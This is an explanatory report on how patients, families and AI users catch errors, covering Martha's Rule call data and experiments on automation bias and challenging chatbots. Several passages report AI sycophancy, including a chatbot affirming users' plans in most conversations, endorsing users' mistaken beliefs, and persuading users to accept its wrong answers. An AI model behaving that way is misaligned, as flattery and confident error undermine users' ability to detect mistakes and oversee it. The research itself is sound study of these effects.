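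When two treatments are equally sound, a doctor who doesn't ask what the patient prefers may pick the wrong one for her. Shared decision-making is well suited to preventing that kind of error. It is less suited to catching factual mistakes, because the doctor and patient both reason from what the doctor has said.

Better recall could help more directly. A patient who remembers that her doctor told her to take a drug once a day can object when the label on the bottle says four times. Even the best-informed group in Sydney remembered only about half of what their doctors had said, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But the trial measured only what patients remembered, not whether they later used it to catch errors. The researchers also coded the questions and the information given in the transcribed consultations without judging whether the doctors' advice was right.

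### A phone number for a different team

In 2021, 13-year-old Martha Mills injured her pancreas when she fell off her bike, and she developed sepsis in hospital. Her family told staff they were worried, but the staff didn't respond, and she died. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* quotes her parents, Merope Mills and Paul Laity, who include "some doctors' resistance to being challenged" among the factors crucial to explaining her death.

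Her parents had already done everything a prompt sheet encourages. They had noticed that something was wrong and spoken up, but the response was inadequate. Martha's Rule, which they campaigned for, is meant to let patients, relatives and carers call for an urgent review by a different team if they think the patient is getting worse and the ward isn't acting on it. Staff can request a review in the same way. They are also supposed to ask every patient at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.

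Under the rule, a mother no longer has to persuade the doctor whose judgement she doubts. The clinicians who review her child didn't make the original decision, so they have less reason to defend it. She may still worry about what the ward staff will think, because they will still be caring for her child after the other team leaves.

### How often were the callers right?

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the first 19 months of data, from September 2024. Reviewers recorded whether each call related to acute deterioration, a rapid worsening of the patient's health.

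| Who called | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Everyone | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, 574 (13%) led to a transfer of care, such as a move to intensive care or a referral to specialists. Another 1,930 (45%) led to other changes in treatment, such as antibiotics, oxygen or a scan. In the remaining 42%, the reviewing clinicians gave advice but changed nothing. Of all calls, a little under one in five concerned a deteriorating patient and led to a change in that patient's care.

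Many callers also had a point when the patient wasn't acutely deteriorating. Of the 9,145 calls that weren't about acute deterioration, 3,340 raised another clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a medication problem, and 3,360 were about communication, including confusion over plans for going home. A late dose of medicine is an error by ordinary standards, even if the patient isn't deteriorating. If the clinical concerns are counted along with the deterioration calls, 57% of all calls had a medical problem behind them.

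A correct call also doesn't prove that someone on the ward had made a mistake. Patients can get worse even under good care, and the ward team may have been about to act. The figures show that the callers had noticed real problems, but not how often the ward team had missed them.

Staff calls about deterioration were right about twice as often as family calls (60% against 29%). This could be because training helps staff tell a dangerous change in breathing from a harmless one, or because staff wait until they are surer before calling. A nurse who calls in another team is going over a colleague's head, so she may do it only when she is nearly certain. Most of her calls would then be right, but she would keep quiet about some patients who needed help. A father with no colleagues to offend might call on a much weaker suspicion. He would be wrong more often but might catch a case that the nurse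 let pass. The two percentages don show how much of the gap comes from better judgement and how much from greater caution.

### Patients the warning scores had passed over

Hospitals already use early warning scores to detect when patients are getting worse, without relying on anyone having the courage to speak up. Staff combine heart rate, temperature and other signs into a score, and a high enough score triggers a review. Families can notice things the score leaves out, such as a child who is unusually quiet or a husband who doesn't seem himself.

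From June 2025, NHS England also asked hospitals what the score had been before each call about acute deterioration. By March 2026, hospitals had recorded an earlier score for 2,255 calls. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score would not have triggered a review. Even so, 254 of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer of care, and 994 led to another change in treatment.

These 1,248 cases are the best evidence in the data that callers notice patients the score misses. In each case, someone called about a patient whose measurements had not triggered an alert, and the clinicians who came changed the patient's care. NHS England says this indicates that the rule is finding patients whose needs the score would not have revealed. But a doctor on the next ward round might have found some of these patients anyway, or their scores might have risen an hour later.

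The 81% would be high even if warning scores worked well for most patients, because people call when they think nobody is responding. If a high score brings a doctor to the bedside, the family has no reason to call, and the case isn't counted. The calls therefore disproportionately concern patients with low scores, so the figure doesn't show that the scores miss four out of five deteriorating patients.

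In the other 439 cases, the score was already high enough to trigger a review, and someone still called. Most of these patients also needed help, with 90 transfers of care and 270 other changes in treatment. Some calls may have come while a review was on its way. In other cases, the hospital may have failed to act on a clear warning, much as staff failed to act on what Martha's parents told them. The data don't distinguish between these two situations.

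### The calls nobody made

Judging how well people catch errors requires two rates. The hit rate is how often people raise a challenge when something is wrong, and the false-alarm rate is how often they raise one when nothing is wrong. The Martha's Rule data give neither rate, because both depend on patients nobody called about.

Two hospitals could publish the same figures even if calls reached very different shares of the patients who needed help. Say each receives 100 calls, 32 of them about a patient who really is deteriorating. If 40 patients in the first hospital deteriorated without an adequate response from the ward, the calls reached 80% of them. If there were 400 such patients in the second, the calls reached only 8%, and 368 patients went without help.

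Finding the missing cases would take a different kind of study. Researchers could start with patients who unexpectedly died or went to intensive care, check whether the ward had responded in time, and ask the families whether they had been worried, whether they knew about the phone line and what stopped them from using it.

It is easier to put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. NHS England puts hospital admissions at about 1.5 million a month, and hospitals recorded 1,180 calls in March 2026. Even if every call had been groundless, false alarms would have involved fewer than 0.1% of admissions. The rate must be higher where the rule is fully in place, because, as NHS England's *Martha's Rule* explains, some hospitals run it only on certain wards. Still, the number of calls is far from overwhelming the system. False alarms can be very rare even when two-thirds of calls turn out not to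 be about deterioration, because so many patients are in hospital and so few are deteriorating unnoticed.

One would expect the share of correct calls to fall as calling becomes easier, because the first callers were probably the most alarmed and later ones may have weaker suspicions. The share of calls related to acute deterioration did fall, from 41% in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) to 38% in its *Martha's Rule Programme September 2025* (2025) and 32% by March 2026, but this is weak support. NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing the reports with one another. Over the same period, dozens of hospital sites joined the scheme and NHS England revised the list of outcomes that sites could choose from.

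If the idea is right, more patients can be helped even as the share of correct calls falls. For example, if calls rise from 100 to 200 and correct calls rise from 40 to 60, the share falls from 40% to 30%, but 20 more patients are helped. Staff also do 80 more reviews that find no deterioration. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how long each one takes and how much harm an unnoticed deterioration does.

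Calls under Martha's Rule are increasing. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by the end of July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. The NHS plans to extend the rule to every accident and emergency department by March 2028. In a pilot, accident and emergency departments at seven hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals) received only 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026, though some led to urgent surgery or intensive care.

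### Who picks up the phone?

People need to know about the Martha's Rule phone line to use it. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), an interim evaluation by the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, draws on three hospital trusts, a national survey and a review of earlier research. According to NHS England's summary, 32% of the 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 knew about the rule, and most of those who knew had heard of it in the news. People with a higher education were four times as likely as others to know about it.

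Patients and families at the three trusts felt that the rule had given them a stronger voice. But the evaluators found barriers for people who may need it most, including those who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment, read poorly or struggle with the language. Removing the fear of offending a doctor does little for a confused man of 85 who may not realise that he is getting worse and has no visitors to notice it for him.

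In the records of actual calls, however, people from the most deprived fifth of areas account for 25.8% of calls about acute deterioration, but only 21.3% of hospital care in general. So poorer patients or their relatives do use the rule, and more than their share of hospital care would suggest. This doesn't show that they find it easy to call, because they may have had more reason to, either because they were sicker or because staff had listened to them less. The early hospitals also volunteered for the scheme, and their patients may not resemble those elsewhere.

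Children depend almost entirely on other people to call. Between November 2024 and March 2026, hospitals recorded 323 calls about acute deterioration in patients aged 18 or under. Families made 280 of them and staff made 43. The patients made none, although 83 of the calls concerned someone aged 13 to 18.

The daily question about how patients feel may reach some of the people who would never pick up the phone. They don't have to decide to speak up, because a member of staff raises the subject, as the encouraging oncologists in Sydney did. Between June 2025 and March 2026, answers to this question prompted 448 calls about acute deterioration, and 80% of those calls led to a transfer of care or a change in treatment. The figure was 71% for calls where staff had asked the question but something else was the prompt. NHS England warns against using its data to compare routes, and these numbers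 leave out patients who said they felt worse and got no review. But the question evidently brings some real problems to light, and the evaluators suggested that hospitals could use it more consistently.

They also found that hospitals needed to do more to tell patients what happened as a result of their calls. Otherwise, a daughter who called about her father's breathing may never learn whether she was right. She may hesitate to call the next time, even if her first call got him the treatment he needed, or she may call again about something the clinicians already know is harmless.

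### Would these patients have got help anyway?

NHS England described the 524 transfers it had recorded by February 2026 as "potentially life-saving interventions". Some of them probably did save lives, but we can't tell how many because the data contain no comparison group. A patient who went to intensive care after her sister called might have gone two hours later without the call, with the same result, or she might have died on the ward. The total includes her in either case. The figures also count calls, so a patient whose family called three times appears three times.

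For the first 11 months only the early sites took part, so researchers could have compared trends in deaths and emergency transfers there with trends at sites that hadn't started. The comparison would have been imperfect, because hospitals that volunteer for a safety scheme may already be better at listening to families. Other things, such as staffing or the way hospitals use warning scores, may also have changed during that time. Assigning starting dates at random would have been a fairer test, but that gets harder as more hospitals join, and the NHS expects all 221 acute inpatient sites to have the rule by the end of 2026.

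The NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* says it is still unclear whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients. The Collaborations' six research centres have begun a national study of this question as part of a three-year programme that started in July 2026. According to the Health Research Authority's *Summative evaluation of Martha's Rule*, researchers will visit 16 NHS trusts for one part of the work, to observe how wards handle deterioration and to interview staff, patients and families, including people who have raised concerns.

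## Do users challenge AI more freely, and at the right moments?

Someone who tells a chatbot it is wrong can close the window, while a family that calls the Martha's Rule number still has to face the ward staff the next morning. Many people feel less judged by an AI than by a person, and in one experiment participants asked an AI more questions than they asked a person. But no experiment seems to have tested whether making it socially easier to challenge an AI helps people catch more of its errors. Records of real conversations suggest that users object mainly when the AI disagrees with them, and only slightly more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

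### Politeness towards computers

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues reported that people were polite even to a desktop computer. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes their 1994 experiment and repeats it. In the original, a computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. The students then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. They gave it an average of 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. People are gentler when the person they are judging asks for the feedback face to face, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way. If chatbot users did this too, they might hesitate to tell a chatbot it had made a mistake.

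That comparison involved only 20 students. When Heyselaar followed the original scripts with 132 people, both groups gave the computer an average score of 5.7. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online record of replications, also lists a failed 2020 attempt to reproduce a related result with robots.

Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while the technology is new. Alternatively, people in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared their data, and so been polite in both rooms. Either way, the computer in these experiments never called itself "I", whereas a chatbot makes conversation, apologises and thanks the user for the correction.

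Reports conflict on whether people soften their disagreement with more talkative machines. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites research by Lumer and colleagues in which people did so even with robots. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites Lumer and Buschmeier for the finding that people save such softening for other people and are more direct with AI. Both could be roughly right if people soften their words less for a machine but don't stop altogether. Whether a user writes "That's wrong" or "Sorry, are you sure about that?" hardly matters for catching errors, as long as she questions the answer.

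### Feeling less judged

There is better evidence that people worry less about how they look to a machine. In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer, who asked about things like how well they slept. Some believed a computer controlled the interviewer, and others believed a woman in another room did. The researchers separately varied who was really in control.

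Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was in control (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also tried less hard to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8), though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Who actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either score. One participant who knew people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The researchers excluded participants who didn't believe what they were told about the interviewer.

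Not everyone expects to feel less judged by an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) let people choose to share an emotional experience with either an AI or a person. The 1,279 who chose the AI thought it would be much less judgmental than a person. The 615 who chose a person expected no difference, so for about a third of the participants, an AI would not have removed any fear of judgement.

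In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), one man said that asking people for help embarrassed him and made him feel he owed them a favour, but asking AI did not. Others were relieved that they could ask AI many questions without annoying anyone. Patients who stay quiet for fear of seeming difficult or stupid might feel the same relief.

These studies concern talking about oneself or asking for help. None measured insinuation anxiety, the worry about seeming to accuse the advisor. People who feel free to ask an AI anything may also use that freedom to ask it what to do. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants discussed a personal decision with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. They asked for a verdict in 20.0% of their messages when the partner was labelled an AI and 11.1% when it was labelled a human. People who want a verdict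 may be less inclined to challenge the one they get.

### Trusting the AI more than the person

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human advisors in live text chats. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told participants whether their advisor was an AI or a person.

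On seven-point scales, participants rated the AI more rational than the human advisors (5.82 against 4.45) and more trustworthy (5.64 against 4.35). They also found it more sycophantic (5.68 against 4.81), meaning it agreed with their first opinion and reassured them about it. Few people found either kind of advisor annoying, but the AI was less annoying than the human advisors.

Participants asked the AI more factual and ethical questions than they asked the human advisors, and they asked for its advice more often, as one would expect if an AI is socially easier to question. But the human advisors were other participants, who probably knew little about malaria nets, so people may have asked the AI more because it could answer. Maier and colleagues didn't record how often participants disagreed with their advisors.

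The AI also gave participants little to disagree with. It affirmed their plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it named an amount, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model was accommodating the user's point of view.

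The advice made no clear difference to how much people donated. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these gaps could easily be due to chance. There was no right amount to give, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have caught an error.

It is also a weak test of the social consequences of challenging an advisor, because an anonymous stranger online has no say over the participant's future care. More than a third of the people with a human advisor didn't even believe they were talking to a human. Among those who did, the AI was no longer significantly less annoying, though it was still more trusted. The researchers asked participants how much they wanted to look like a good person to their advisor, which comes close to measuring concern about social consequences, but they don't report whether the answers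 differed between AI and human advisors.

The higher trust in the AI could work against user oversight by leaving people with fewer doubts to raise.

### When the chatbot is friendlier

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to linking an AI's social manner to the errors people catch. The experiment gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Half the chatbots were neutral, and half were warm, opening with "Amazing question!" and using emojis. Participants could question the chatbot further or look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

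People may find it harder to reject an answer from a friendly advisor. When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer, after adjusting for factors such as trust and familiarity with the topic (p = 0.030). But warmth didn't significantly reduce the number of these questions people got right. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

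The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though that effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more agreeable in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. It is also unclear whether politeness played a part, because participants didn't have to tell the chatbot when they rejected its suggestion. Yazan and colleagues think the warm style may have influenced participants without their noticing. The difference between the chatbots was also modest, with people rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

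People showed no detectable difference in how often they checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Checking depended much more on the person. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Those who checked every answer had a chance to find the errors, but they spent just as much effort checking the right answers.

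*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) also varied a chatbot's warmth, but its participants judged a budget for a fictional project, a task with no correct answer. A direct test would present the same advisor to some people as an AI and to others as a human expert, plant errors in its advice, and count how often each group challenged the wrong answers and the right ones. It could also vary whether the advisor invited people to disagree.

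### What users do in real conversations

Records of real conversations show how often users criticise an AI's work, though not what the same people would have said to a human expert. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. An AI classifier sorted each conversation by the main way the user treated Claude's output. Users most often adapted it to their own needs. Others critiqued it, which meant taking a critical stance and asking for specific changes. Critique was most common in tasks of moderate importance, such as documents for colleagues, where it was the main response in 18% of conversations. Outright rejection was the main response in 1% to 2% of conversations at every level of importance.

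Users adapted and critiqued the output less in the most serious tasks, such as legal contracts, than in tasks one level below. The share of conversations that were mainly about understanding the output rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues warn that oversight may be weakening where it matters most. But someone who asks what a clause in a contract means may be checking it, so part of the change could be a shift from blunt challenges to gentler ones.

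In about half of all conversations, something slowed the user down, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. When users responded by challenging Claude's reasoning, 81.5% of those conversations ended productively, one of the highest rates for any response. An AI classifier counted a conversation as productive if it judged that the trouble had led to clarification, refinement or learning. It didn't test whether the challenge made the final decision more likely to be right, so a conversation might well count as productive even if the user talked Claude out of a correct answer and left satisfied. The figures may also miss mistakes that nobody noticed, since those wouldn't necessarily have slowed the user down.

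Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked more closely at checking. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 and records which of 11 behaviours users showed that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled AI use. In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations than in the others, and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

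These drops are small, but one might have expected an increase, because users who refined Claude's work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as users who didn't, and people were more likely to refine the work when Claude was producing a document or program. Yet they asked fewer questions in those conversations about whether the work was right.

Anthropic suggests that a finished-looking report may make people think someone has already checked it. It also offers two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an app's layout. Users may also check the work somewhere else, for instance by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. A programmer who runs the code and sees it fail has tested it better than one who asks Claude whether it works.

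The comparison is also a correlation, and the conversations came from people who had several exchanges with Claude in one week, many of them probably early adopters. An AI classifier marked each behaviour as present or absent, so one passing question counted as much as thorough questioning. Anthropic didn't record whether Claude's work contained errors. Less questioning would be sensible if the finished documents were more accurate, though Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks.

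### Users object to disagreement more than to error

Finding out whether people challenge an AI at the right moments requires knowing when it was wrong. Xindi Huang attempts this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Huang selected replies in which the chatbot clearly disputed or endorsed a position the user had stated, and looked at what the user wrote next. Huang counted a response as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected the reply, or insisted on the original position. Among users who answered, 20.5% pushed back after the chatbot disputed their position, and 8.2% after it endorsed their position.

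An AI judge also rated whether the chatbot's position was correct, which made less difference:

| What the chatbot did | Users who pushed back when it was judged right | Users who pushed back when it was judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

For disputes, users therefore objected to 23.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers (the hit rate) and 19.3% of its correct ones (the false-alarm rate). These percentages imply that the chatbot was right in roughly 73 of every 100 disputes. Users would object to about 14 of those 73 correct answers and about 6 of the 27 wrong ones. So about 70% of their objections would be to correct answers, and 21 of the 27 wrong answers would go unchallenged.

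Users may be more discerning than this. Huang decided to compare right and wrong answers only after seeing other results, so this part of the study is exploratory. The ratings are also uncertain, since a second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first. By the second judge's ratings, users pushed back against 14% of correct disputes and 27% of incorrect ones, a much better record than the first judge's ratings gave them. Rating errors would tend to make the two rates look more alike than they are, because some right answers would be counted as wrong and vice versa. In disputes, "wrong" also often meant that the chatbot had objected or refused without good reason, which a user can resent without spotting any factual error.

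The comparison between disputes and endorsements also has weaknesses. Huang didn't assign users to be contradicted or supported, and the two sets of conversations differ in topic and period. The disputes were also unusually clear. In a random sample of 50 disputes, only 8% to 10% of users pushed back, though a sample that small has a wide margin of error. The main figures exclude users who left without replying, and slightly more users left after a dispute than after an endorsement.

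In Huang's figures, users pushed back more often when the AI correctly disputed their belief (19.3%) than when it mistakenly endorsed it (12.2%). If this pattern holds, users will tend to question an AI that contradicts them, even when it is right, more than one that confirms their mistakes. One possible reason is that users have to doubt their own belief before they can object to a chatbot that agrees with them. Fear of offending the chatbot is an unlikely reason.

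People don't always dislike being contradicted. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice on dilemmas and favoured an advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision. That is easier to accept than being told you have just said something false. The study also didn't test whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

A chatbot that usually agrees with its users will therefore face few objections, even when it is wrong. Suppose the patient with the sinus infection tells a chatbot that amoxicillin should be fine for her because it isn't a penicillin, and the chatbot wrongly agrees. She could contradict it without embarrassment, but she has no reason to because it agreed with her.

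## Why do users miss AI errors when nothing stops them from speaking?

Users can miss an AI's errors even when it isn't agreeing with them. In experiments, students, radiologists and paid online participants have all adopted wrong advice they could have rejected without offending anyone. Some weren't looking for errors, and others didn't know enough to recognise one. Routine questions might help both groups, but the evidence is weak, and in one study an AI persuaded some doubtful users to accept its mistakes.

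### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. If a chatbot tells the patient with the sinus infection that amoxicillin is safe for people who react to penicillin, and she takes it, she makes an error of commission. Suppose instead that she asks the chatbot to summarize her prescription and medical history, and it doesn't mention that they conflict. If she assumes the drug is safe because the chatbot didn't mention a problem, she makes an error of omission.

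Omissions give a reader less to react to. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, points out that a clinician can correct a false statement on the page but has to notice that something is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited notes that a language model had drafted. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted both, and the least experienced left them in. The researchers also found six omissions in the drafts, but these were probably minor, because physicians writing the same notes by hand left out the same item 58% of the time.

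An AI can avoid giving bad advice by staying silent when it is unsure, but people may read the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this by randomly assigning people to see either all of an AI's predictions about clinical cases or only those it didn't withhold. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but people missed more of the conditions that were present.

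### Why people stop looking

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. People with several things to watch spend less time on whatever seems least likely to go wrong. This is often sensible. If an AI errs once in 100 answers and each check takes ten minutes, a user who checks everything spends nearly 17 hours for each error she finds. Checking less becomes a problem when a user checks just as little on questions where the AI is much less reliable.

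*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues built up this kind of trust on purpose. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

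Fluent writing may also make people less wary. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that a language model's well-worded explanations make its advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence may be research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, in which people given fluent AI help with office work felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

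The remaining obstacle is the effort of forming one's own view, without which a user has nothing to compare the advice with. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 77 people from two universities to do three tasks with a chatbot instructed to give false information. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. Those who kept the fewest errors tended to read the task carefully before consulting the AI. One said, "I had a rough outline in my mind". Those who kept the most errors often pasted in whole paragraphs without editing them. The study doesn't establish that reading first helped, because careful people may be more likely both to read first and to catch errors.

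AI advice can also mislead people who have already formed their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved their estimate across a 25% threshold, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The researchers report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The rate must have been higher among assessments where the AI could have misled someone, because in many of the 560 its advice was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

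### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that people follow an AI without any social pressure. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline any question by writing "I don't know" or leaving it blank.

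The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would have to guess. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong. In the first experiment, some participants could send each question to the live model. In later experiments, they saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier. The advice appeared only on request until the last experiment, which displayed it automatically.

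In three of the experiments, the researchers also paid half the participants for accuracy. These people gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy? | Declined: no AI | Declined: with AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1a.** Live AI, on request | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | not given | not given |
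| **1b.** Recorded answers, on request | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | not given | not given |
| **2.** As 1b, with confidence ratings | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **3.** As 1b, with reminders of the payment | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **4.** As 3, but advice always shown | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

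Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. In Experiments 2 to 4, it also reduced unpaid participants' correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In Experiment 3, the share of questions they got wrong rose from about 40% to 87%.

People were also much surer of these answers, so they had little reason to question the AI. In Experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, the average rating on a 100-point scale rose from 29.6 to 75.9 among unpaid participants and from 37.7 to 73.5 among those paid for accuracy.

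Marcoccia and colleagues infer that the advice made people abandon answers they knew or could have worked out. Some of the lost answers may instead have been lucky guesses, because the scoring was generous. Green, brown and blue all counted as correct for the colour of a cartoon turtle, so someone who had never seen the film could easily guess right.

Payment helped only partly. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six in Experiment 3, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants) and got more answers right. They also did better in Experiment 4, where they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so some of them must have overridden it. Payment made people with AI access decline more often in Experiments 3 and 4, but not in Experiment 2. They still declined far less than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on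 declining, but they found no sign of this.

The paid participants in Experiment 3 who had access to the AI got about 16% of questions right and 76% wrong. Under the payment rule they would have lost about 36 cents each over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI. They could have lost nothing by declining every question.

Participants didn't talk with the AI or need to contradict it. They could reject its answer by typing a different one or leaving the box empty, so fear of giving offence can't explain much of what they did. But they had no feedback showing that the advice was bad, and following a fluent answer is reasonable when an AI is usually right. Nobody has tested whether people are as quick to stop answering "I don't know" when the AI is reliable. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered these questions correctly, except the hardest one, about what vehicle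 a character drives.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Wrong advice can mislead doctors too, even though diagnosis is part of their job. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received its ordinary recommendations, while for the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

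Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in gave their diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% with ordinary advice and 73.3% with advice that included planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time with ordinary advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the adjusted gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

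The trial report attributes the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI. A physician who recognised a planted error and ignored it could still have scored lower than a colleague who had received the right diagnosis from the AI. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect the lack of a correct AI diagnosis rather than misplaced trust.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses throughout, but doctors could see them in only some consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% if not. Much of the agreement with the AI's mistakes would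 have happened anyway, because the cases were hard and doctors and AI tended to make the same errors. The remaining difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The assistant still helped overall. Doctors who could see its suggestions included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% when they couldn't. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

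*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop trusting a faulty AI once they saw the results. The study gave 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered.

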